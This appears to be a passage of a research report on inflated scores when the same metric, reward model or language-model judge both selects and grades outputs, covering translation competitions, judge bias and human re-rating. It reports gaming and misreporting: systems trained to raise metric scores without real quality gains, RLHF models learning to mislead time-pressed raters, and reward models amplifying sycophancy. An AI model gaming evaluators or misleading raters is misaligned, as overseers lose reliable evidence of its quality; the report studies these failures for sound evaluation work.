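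Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in the same way, though less strongly. Pombal and colleagues think this is likely because the two metrics' scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75. COMET's average fell slightly when BLEURT was used for selection, so the averages alone would have hidden the effect. But COMET's scores for those translations were still higher than their chrF scores would normally predict. In the three other language pairs that the researchers tested, each metric's average rose when the other was used for selection.

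Neither that correlation nor chrF can show whether COMET's scores are too high. The researchers repeated the comparison with human scores from the 2024 competition held by WMT, an annual machine translation conference. COMET again scored Tower-v2, which had used COMET to choose its output, too high relative to the human scores. Some of this difference may have causes other than selection, because the comparison system, GPT-4, also writes differently in other ways.

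The distortion also occurred outside conventional metrics, when Prometheus 2, a language model trained as a judge, chose Chinese-to-English translations. Its own average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Using a metric to filter training data had a milder effect. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model on 80,000 translations that a metric had picked from a pool of 10 million. Filtering beat a random choice of training data by most of the metrics, but it was harder to tell which filter was best because each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own picks.

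### MintAdjust, a correction without human ratings

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction called MintAdjust. Suppose a system has used COMET to choose its translations. The method works in three steps:

1. Score translations that COMET did not choose, using COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a statistical model to predict the COMET score from the other metrics' scores.
3. For the chosen translations, report the predicted COMET score and discard the actual one.

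If COMET overrates a translation for a reason that no other metric shares, neither the other scores nor the prediction rises. The prediction does rise if all the metrics overrate the translation. The researchers acknowledge that the input metrics are biased, and hope that using many of them dilutes the bias.

Under the normal model, such a correction can err in either direction. In the earlier example of a selector and one other scorer, n was 16 and the true gain was 1.25. If the two scorers' errors are independent, predicting the selector's score from the other scorer's gives a gain of only 0.62, because the prediction shrinks a noisy score towards the average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the predicted gain is 1.40. The researchers applied the same correction to every competing system, which makes this less of a problem for a ranking than for an absolute score.

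They tested MintAdjust on the WMT24 results for Tower-v2 in 11 language pairs. They measured soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the confidence that one system beats another based on the metric's scores with the confidence based on human ratings. It equals 1 when the two confidence levels match exactly.

| Evaluator | Tower-v2 against all systems | Tower-v2 against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
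| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET (the selector) | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust beat uncorrected COMET by 0.0001 overall. It did better for English to Japanese (0.60 against 0.55) but worse for English to Ukrainian (0.72 against 0.81), and the gains and losses across the 11 language pairs almost cancelled out. For the strongest systems, the margin was 0.007. That comparison covers only 32 pairings of systems, so a complete reversal in one of them would change the average by about 0.03.

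Other versions did better. The best one used only metrics that need a reference, learned from the translations of all the other systems, and scored 0.8656. It was the highest of 18 versions scored on the same test, so its score probably includes some selection bias too. All three versions with reference-based metrics scored at least 0.85, which suggests that part of the improvement is real.

In the rest of the table, replacing COMET as the evaluator with XCOMET-XL or MetricX-XL did not make the ranking of Tower-v2 any more accurate. Replacing it with chrF, the metric least like COMET, made the ranking far less accurate. An evaluator needs to be accurate as well as different from the metric that selected the translations, because an inaccurate one may be biased in some other way that selection also affects.

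### The 2024 and 2025 competitions

In the 2024 WMT translation competition, Tower-v2 came first in all 11 language pairs of the automatic ranking, but not in the human ranking. For English to Chinese, for example, people rated GPT-4 best. Tower-v2 had chosen its output by MBR decoding with COMET, whereas the automatic ranking used MetricX-XL and CometKiwi-XL, according to Pombal and colleagues. The automatic ranking was still too favourable to Tower-v2, even though the organisers used different metrics from the one that selected its output.

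Selection is a likely cause of that gap, but its exact contribution is unknown because the organisers had only the version of Tower-v2 that used it. Selection didn't make the system bad. *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task on Chat Translation* (2024), which covers a separate competition for translating customer-service chats, reports that a related Unbabel entry that also picked its output with a metric had the best results for most language pairs and criteria, though this result doesn't isolate the effect of selection either.

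The gap was larger in the 2025 competition and had a different cause. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, led the automatic ranking in every language pair but one. Human evaluators ranked it lower in most of them, and it tied for first only in English to Italian and English to Korean. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that its training explains the difference. The developers used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA, a method that prompts a language model to grade translations. The organisers' summary of the systems lists no MBR decoding or QE reranking for it. Its inflated rank is therefore evidence that metrics share errors, but not about best-of-n.

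The automatic ranking again used none of the exact scorers from training. It combined XCOMET-XL, a smaller relative of XCOMET-XXL, with CometKiwi-XL, MetricX-24 and two GEMBA judges based on other language models. The automatic scores below come from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) and compare Shy-hunyuan-MT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall in the human evaluation. Higher is better in every row.

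| Evaluator | Czech: Shy | Czech: Gemini | Estonian: Shy | Estonian: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.628 | 0.590 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.720 | 0.700 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.5 | −6.2 | −7.3 | −8.0 |
| GEMBA with Command A | 83.7 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 74.1 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 87.8 | 90.7 |
| Human raters | 87.1 | 88.7 | 70.3 | 78.8 |

For translations from English into both languages, all three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while people preferred Gemini. Even MetricX-24, which comes from a different family than the metric used in training, ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT higher. Averaging the five automatic scores did not help enough, because most of them also favored Shy-hunyuan-MT. It was still a strong system. Among the entries that met the competition's limits on size and openness, people rated it best in 10 language pairs.

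Some gaps between the automatic and human rankings have causes other than optimising for metrics. For English to Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first automatically, but people gave it 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic when the task asked for the Egyptian variety, and that quality-estimation metrics would probably miss this. People also gave only 3.7 points to CommandR7B, a general-purpose language model added by the organisers. Because the metrics didn't detect the wrong variety of Arabic, they would have misled the organisers even if no one had trained a system on metrics.

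Two entries that did select their output had very different results with human raters. Laniqo used MBR decoding and QE reranking. For English to Czech, it had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score, but people placed it near the bottom of the 20 translations they rated, with 66.1 points. Algharb used the same two methods and won the human evaluation for English to Chinese, although three systems had beaten it in the automatic ranking. These results show that a system that selects with metrics can still be the best, but its metric scores are poor evidence that it is. Both teams also fine-tuned their models, so neither result measures the effect of selection alone.

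The organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, had warned that their preliminary ranking might favour systems that rerank their output. They had added the language-model judges as a safeguard, but some teams had already used GEMBA as a reward. They also warned that the scores of different trained metrics are often highly correlated.

The bias could also affect which systems people evaluated. There were too many entries for people to rate them all, so the organisers used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. A system that had gained rank by optimising for metrics could take the place of a better one, which would then get no human evaluation. WMT (2026) again planned to have people evaluate the systems in the 2026 competition.

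## Can a language-model judge serve as the independent evaluator?

A language-model judge can catch errors that a reward model misses, but the two are only partly independent. Both may have been trained on similar text and labels, and both tend to overrate wrong answers that look right. In the 2025 translation competition, the judge based on GPT-4.1 agreed with the human raters rather than the trained metrics, but for Estonian the judge based on Command A agreed with the metrics.

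### How a judge differs from a reward model

A judge is usually a general language model that receives a question, an answer and grading instructions. It doesn't need training on the comparisons used to train the reward model, so it doesn't learn from flaws in them, such as mislabelled pairs. The instructions can also include criteria the reward model never learned to measure, such as whether each claim has a source. A judge's verdicts often vary from run to run, but this noise averages out if the judge had no part in the selection.

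Many judges also write out their reasoning before they give a score. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares such judges with models trained to output a score directly. In one test, the evaluators had to find the first wrong step in a math solution. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with no special training as a grader, scored 79.3 out of 100 when it checked each step separately. A trained scorer with more than twice as many parameters got 78.3. When the evaluators were used to select answers, choosing among 8 with a reasoning judge beat choosing among 64 with a direct scorer by 4.3% to 6.6% for the same computing budget.

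A judge that reworks a calculation can reject a well-presented wrong solution that the reward model overrated, so some of its errors should differ from the reward model's. But these tests measured only accuracy, which doesn't show how many errors the two share.

### Labels and text from the judge's own family

A judge can share errors with a reward model because the judge labelled the reward model's training data. If GPT-4o labelled the training comparisons and then grades the answers that the reward model picked, GPT-4o is likely to overrate some of those answers for the same reasons the reward model did.

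Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The same three models then compared the students' answers to two sets of chatbot questions.

The preference leakage score measures how much a judge favours its own student. For each student, the researchers calculated how far the win rate from its own judge exceeded the mean of the two judges' win rates, as a percentage of that mean. If a student's own judge gives it 62% and the other judge gives it 38%, the mean is 50% and the excess is 12/50, or 24%. The score is the average excess for the two students.

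With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias is therefore common but not universal. For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
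| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family, same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias was almost as strong in a second generation of student models. Judging with a different model from the same series reduced it by more than half, and judging with a model from an older series almost removed it. The older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker, so the distance between the models may not be the only reason for the drop.

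A reward model learns from a judge's labels rather than its text, and labels seem to transmit less bias. When GPT-4o and Gemini only marked the better answer in each pair, and the student models were trained on those marks, the score was 5.2%. This is the closest available evidence for such reward models, but it comes from training a student once. Using a reward model to pick the best of many answers could pass on more or less of the judge's bias.

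Much of the bias came from the answers' style, format and wording. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format instead lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. The judges favoured their students' answers even though they could identify them only about as accurately as by guessing.

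Judges and reward models can also share biases without any such link. Zhou cites earlier findings that language-model judges favour longer answers, and that both people and models trained on their preferences can prefer a convincingly written answer to a correct one. A reward model trained on human choices and a judge from an unrelated developer could therefore both overrate the same long, convincing answer.

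### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers too highly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) attributes it to judges giving higher scores to text that resembles what they would write, and notes that the preference extends to answers from other models in the same family.

In best-of-n sampling, all the candidates usually come from one model. If a judge from that model's family scores every candidate too high by the same amount, the bias cancels out when the chosen answer is compared with an unselected one, but not when it is compared with an answer from another company's system. The bias also distorts the measured gain from selection if it is larger for the most typical answers and the selector favours those answers too.

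A judge's preference for its own answers can also be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. On the mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in about 97% of the cases where it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because its own answer was seldom the wrong one.

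The 86% could come from favouritism or from an inability to tell which answer is right. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being better, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Favouritism cannot explain the chance of about 43% that it gave those.

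Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Some judges rate their own answers too low. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found self-preference biases from −38% to +90%, measured against other judges' ratings.

For best-of-n, a judge from another family therefore removes only the smaller part of the problem. The larger part is that judges often accept wrong answers to questions they can't answer themselves, whoever wrote the answers. Reasoning before the verdict might help. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers, but with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models became more biased.

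### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

A second judge will catch fewer of the first one's errors if both models find the same questions hard and make the same mistakes on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In the second, with 349 models and mostly nine wrong options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

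Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) linked this similarity to judging in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's real accuracy and how closely its mistakes matched the judge's.

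Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). A judge's marks correlated with its similarity to the model at 0.84 on average, and at 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

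Goel and colleagues caution that these correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. Choosing the most capable judges may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more similar.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of judges and prompts to check product labels for online shops. Two judges' errors were less correlated when the judges came from different families (0.34 on average) than when they came from the same family (0.53).

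The shared-error formula implies that a judge from the same family would leave 53% of the inflation, and a judge from another family 34%, if the errors of a selector and an equally accurate evaluator were correlated to the same degree. These are rough estimates, because the correlations come from different items, while best-of-n depends on errors among answers to the same prompt.

A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority vote of 100 people as the correct answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as this number of independent judges:

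k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the items, so some of these errors are defensible minority readings. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which used pairs of chatbot answers, ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

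For best-of-n, the more important correlation is the one between the judges and the selector, which a larger panel does not reduce.

Researchers still often call a judge independent because it is a different model from the selector. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B or a Qwen model to choose among up to 40 answers, and an "independent" GPT-OSS-120B to grade the choice. GPT-OSS-20B is a smaller version of that grader. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40, a factor of 2.2. In the normal model, the gain in an evaluator's score grows by a factor of 2.1 over that range whether or not the evaluator shares the selector's errors, so the steady rise is not evidence that the grader was independent.

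### Judges choosing among 16 programs

Zhou's coding experiments show how inflated a judge's verdicts become when it grades its own choices. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems. A judge classified each program as correct or incorrect from the problem and the code alone, without running the program or seeing a solution. The system then picked one of the accepted programs, and hidden unit tests checked whether it worked by running it on sample inputs and checking its output.

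When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the judged pass rate rose from about 0.47 with one program to 0.88 with 16. The tested pass rate barely changed, so the gap between the two widened to 0.588.

A pass-or-fail judge can produce such a gap even if it rejects most wrong programs. Suppose all 16 programs for a problem are wrong, and the judge accepts each one with 20% probability, independently of the others. It will then accept at least one 97% of the time. If it accepts only 5% of wrong programs, the figure is still 56%.

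The gap can't exceed the share of chosen programs that are wrong, which was 0.71 here. This kind of inflation is therefore most dangerous on tasks the language model usually fails. When Zhou tested single answers to competition-level mathematics problems, 64% of which the model solved, the gap was only 0.086.

When other judges chose from the same 1,920 programs, the gap was 0.378 for Qwen3-8B and 0.522 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was −0.106 with strict grading instructions and 0.722 with lenient ones, so changing the wording alone could turn an underestimate into a large overestimate.

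In all of these results, each judge graded its own picks, so the results measure same-scorer inflation in several judges but don't show how one judge would grade another's picks.

The evidence of shared error comes from a separate test on unselected programs. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.38 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Qwen3-8B, the strictest of the three, accepted 25.7% of the wrong programs. About 64% of those also passed both other judges, compared with the 27% expected under independence. If Qwen3-8B were the selector, requiring approval from both other judges would therefore still let through most of the wrong programs it accepted.

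These figures come from only about 70 wrong programs in each of three runs. Two of the judges belong to the same model family, and one of those two generated the programs. The test used unselected programs, which may differ from those chosen by best-of-16 selection.

Zhou found that errors carry over between model families when a language model trains on a judge's verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions without writing out its reasoning first, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. Its accuracy stayed at about 20%, but judges that had played no part in the training accepted more of its wrong answers. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. The effect is probably smaller in best-of-n, which changes the answers less than training does.

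### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. On the school mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers even when instructed to solve the problem independently. When it had to write "My answer" and a result first, it accepted 1.2%, although the candidate's answer was visible the whole time. Its own answers were right 97% of the time, so it could solve the problems but tended to accept the candidate's answer unless it first wrote down its own.

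If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts an answer only if it exactly matches its own, it can accept a wrong answer only when it has reached the same one. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems.

If the judge solves each problem once and compares all the candidates with that answer, its error rate limits how often it can pass a wrong pick, for any n. A judge that is wrong on 10% of problems can pass a wrong pick on at most 10% of them. If it solves the problem again for each candidate, it has another chance each time to make the same mistake as the candidate.

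Programs are harder to match, because two correct programs can look completely different. For the coding problems, Zhou had the judge commit to a sketch of an algorithm before grading, and in a further test to a complete program. These are the gaps with 16 candidates, again with each judge grading its own picks:

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Sketch first | Complete program first |
|---|---|---|---|
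| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | — | 0.308 | — |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | — | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Committing first reduced the gap by 40% for the 8B judge, but it made the 1.7B judge worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy needs a judge that can solve the task. Even the 14B judge had a gap of about 0.2, probably in part because a judge can also make mistakes when deciding whether a program matches a sketch. Today's leading models are far larger and could solve more of the problems, but they would face the same difficulty on harder ones.

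Shared mistakes remain a weakness even when answers can be matched exactly. In one experiment, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, like a judge that solves every question without seeing the candidate answer. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. Zhou also notes that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

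The method also requires an answer that can be matched, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. A judge could write its own condolence letter before grading another, but a good letter need not resemble the judge's. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and suggests that the judge might commit to grading criteria or tests instead of an answer.

### Unit tests and exact answers

Unit tests check a program's behavior and answer keys check the final answer, so a confident explanation or a long derivation doesn't affect the result. These checks are therefore less likely to make the same errors as a reward model or judge.

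Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. A median function may work on lists of odd length but fail on lists of even length, and it would still pass a test set containing only odd-length lists. A judge reading the code could easily miss the same case, so an incomplete test set can share errors with a judge. Chen and colleagues graded programs with MBPP+, a version of an older coding benchmark with more robust tests.

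Tests also lose their independence if the system uses them to choose the program. If a test set passes 5% of wrong programs, it will often pass at least one of 16 wrong programs, as would a judge that accepts 5% of them. Choosing that program and reporting that it passed would be same-scorer inflation again. A second set of tests, hidden during selection, would expose many of these programs but miss any fault that neither set covers.

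Checking exact answers can also pass a solution that reaches the right number through invalid reasoning, or reject a correct answer because of its format. In Zhou's test on 30 competition mathematics problems, the checker could not read the final answer in 31.9% of attempts. Counting these as wrong could make the judge's pass rate look more inflated than it is. Zhou therefore repeated the comparison for single answers using only complete, readable attempts, and the judge's pass rate was still 14 percentage points too high.

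Unit tests don't usually measure whether code is easy to maintain, and no answer key can be used to check whether a research report represents its sources fairly. For these and many other qualities, a language-model judge may be the only automatic evaluator available, but it often misses specific faults.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language-model judges by planting a single known fault in research reports and in records of how AI agents had produced them. A judge detected the fault if it scored the original strictly higher than the altered version. None of the 14 judges detected more than 55% of the faults in any of the three main categories. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on faults in the final reports, detecting 47.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 35.0% of them, and GPT-OSS-120B, the grader in the study with up to 40 answers, detected 46.5%.

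These figures mean that a judge often scored a report with an unsupported claim or a similar fault at least as high as the same report without it. Because equal scores counted as failures, the figures don't show that the judges did worse than a coin toss. If the selector and the judge both overlook a fault, the judge's grade will not reveal it.

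## What can human re-rating settle?

Fresh human ratings remove the inflation that comes from the selector's random noise and from errors that only machines make, but not the inflation from errors that people and the selector share. For example, a reward model trained on hurried people's choices may pick answers that other hurried people overrate.

### When a human rating counts as true quality

The shared-error formula applies to human raters as it does to any other evaluator. If a reward model overrates certain words because of its pretraining, a human rater is unlikely to share that error, so the error doesn't inflate the human grade. Random mistakes caused by the rater's carelessness don't inflate it either.

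Suppose again that n = 16 and that quality and the selector's error each have a variance of 1. Of the error variance, 0.4 comes from mistakes that only the selector makes, 0.4 from mistakes that hurried raters also make but careful raters don't, and 0.2 from mistakes that even careful raters make. The selector's own score then shows a gain of 2.50. Hurried raters would report 2.00 and careful raters 1.50, while the true gain is 1.25.

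The purpose of the evaluation determines whether such a gap is an error. If a company wants to know which answers its users like, the preferences of a representative sample of users define quality, including any preference for long answers. If the question is whether a proof is valid, human ratings are only estimates, and a large majority of raters can be wrong.

### Summaries picked from up to 2,048 drafts

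*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test with models now many generations old. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, and a scorer picked one. The scorer was either one of three reward models or ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. People then judged the selected summaries.

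When ROUGE selected the outputs, human preference peaked at a small n, at a low level, and then declined. The reward models' picks reached a substantially higher preference rate, and their quality held up much better as n rose. The average reward of the picks kept rising with n.

The paper's better-known results, including summaries that people preferred to human-written ones, come from reinforcement learning. In one of those experiments, light training against a reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to human preference. The heavier training also moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n can. Measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two models' outputs differ, best-of-2048 is about 6.6 from the starting model, while one of the heavily trained models was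 at 250. At equal average reward, people judged summaries from reinforcement learning and best-of-n about equally good.

The human ratings were a reasonable measure of what the researchers wanted. An earlier project had produced summaries that its hired labelers rated highly but its researchers rated rather low, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely. The labelers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

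Human re-rating can expose a reward model's bias only where people don't share it. In a test from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers improved existing summaries, and other people and the reward models then chose between the old and new versions. When the improved version was shorter, people chose it 76% of the time and the largest reward model chose it 66% of the time. When it was longer, both chose it 89% of the time. Fresh human ratings would expose the ten-point difference on shorter summaries, but not a preference for length that people and the reward model share. The paper reports that the labelers did tend to prefer longer summaries.

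### Recent human ratings of best-of-n outputs

In the translation study described above, human raters mostly saw no improvement from selection by a single metric, but experts have found real gains in mathematics. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with a background in olympiad mathematics graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. Standard best-of-n selection raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and a method that ranked the candidates raised it to 47%.

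The judges usually saw a list of possible faults that a language model had compiled. In the best-of-n experiments, where a language-model judge selected the outputs, the researchers withheld these lists so that the same kind of bias could not affect both the selection and the ratings.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed in 90.4% of cases. If each judge errs independently with probability p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives an error rate of about 5%. Independent errors of this size shrink the measured gain from selection by a tenth, because the judges fail some correct proofs and pass some wrong ones regardless of which method picked them.

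Agreement between judges, like agreement between two reward models, can't reveal errors they share. If every judge missed a flaw in 4% of the proofs, the same 90.4% agreement would correspond to an error rate of about 9%. This is a realistic concern, since most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake.

Writing has no answer key, so gains there are harder to interpret. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on expert-edited passages and used it to choose among several revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers agreed with its rankings 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. Grading with the same reward model would have shown 100% agreement. Some of the disagreement is probably due to differences in taste among the writers.

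Human scores can also be used to select outputs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares the proofs an automatic grader picks from up to 16 candidates with a "human-oracle" curve, which represents picking by human score. The automatic picks come close to that curve, with an average score of 4.14 out of 7 at n = 16. But if the same human scores are used to pick and grade the proofs, the curve is inflated too, and a fair upper limit needs a second human grade for each pick.

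### How raters come to share the selector's errors

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is an example of a human weakness that can pass into a reward model and then affect which answers it selects. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

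As n grew, best-of-n picked agreeing answers more often on those questions and less often on the others. We can estimate how strong this effect can be by replacing quality with agreement in the earlier quantile formula. Suppose 20% of answers agree with the user overall, with the rate rising steadily from 10% among the lowest-scoring answers to 30% among the highest. Best-of-16 then picks an agreeing answer about 29% of the time.

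People sometimes make the same mistakes as the reward model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used best-of-4096 to find the most convincing answers from a deliberately sycophantic model. In a non-negligible share of cases, people preferred these answers to truthful corrections, and the reward model for Claude 2 also scored them higher. Human re-rating would therefore have approved some of the sycophantic answers that the reward model selected.

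The effect in ordinary preference data seems modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three data sets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Fatigue could have a similar effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on the rule that longer is better, which a reward model can then exploit. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that confident or complex wording makes people more likely to believe a statement. If the re-raters work under the same conditions as the people who labelled the training data, they may well make the same mistakes. Adding more raters would not help, since even unanimous annotators may be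 mistaken, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023) points out.

### When approval rose without correctness

The most direct experiment on misled raters used reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the text, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they were paid more for correct judgements.

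Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The table also shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

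The programming experiment deliberately imitated hurried raters. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test that the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training, so they hadn't become lazier.

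Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic. In the question-answering experiments, the reward model never saw the text and the language model usually saw too little of it to find the answer, so persuasion was almost the only way to get a higher reward. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these bugs in one experiment, training improved accuracy instead, but they did not repeat the human ratings.

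The dispute leaves it unclear how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead people. The dispute matters less for whether people under time pressure can grade correctness, because they accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs even before training. The danger of misleading people is probably smaller in best-of-n, since selection can't teach a model new ways to do it.

### A design that limits shared error

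A good re-rating uses people who did not label the reward model's training data and, preferably, did not write the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own questions favour agreement more, because they may share the misconception in the question.

Each rater compares the selected answer with a random one from the same pool of n. Both answers come from the same model and prompt, so a win rate above 50% must come from selection or chance. If the random answer is drawn only from the n − 1 rejected answers, the win rate slightly overstates the benefit of selection, because the rejected answers are worse than the pool average whenever selection works. Multiplying the lead over 50% by (n − 1)/n corrects this. With n = 4, a win rate of 60% against the rejected answers becomes 57.5%.

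The rater must not know which answer the reward model selected or what it scored, and the answers should appear in random order. The graders in *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, see answers under neutral names, shuffled separately for each grader. They learn which model wrote which answer only after grading them all. Blinding can't hide length or style, so it doesn't stop a rater from rewarding them. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much length mattered by fitting a model that predicted people's choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Adjusting for length in this way can also remove real differences in quality, if the longer answer is better because it contains more.

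For factual work, raters need enough time and something to check the answer against. The correct answers in the question-answering experiment above came from three to five readers with no time limit. *IMProofBench* shows graders a sample solution beside each answer. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers write down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss.

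Some answers require expert graders. *QEDBENCH* (2026) matched 48 evaluators to university-level proofs in the fields they publish in. Where possible, two evaluators graded each proof, and a third settled disagreements. They were told to give full credit for a valid proof that differed from the reference solution, since graders who rely on an answer key can otherwise mark down correct work.

### How many comparisons are enough?

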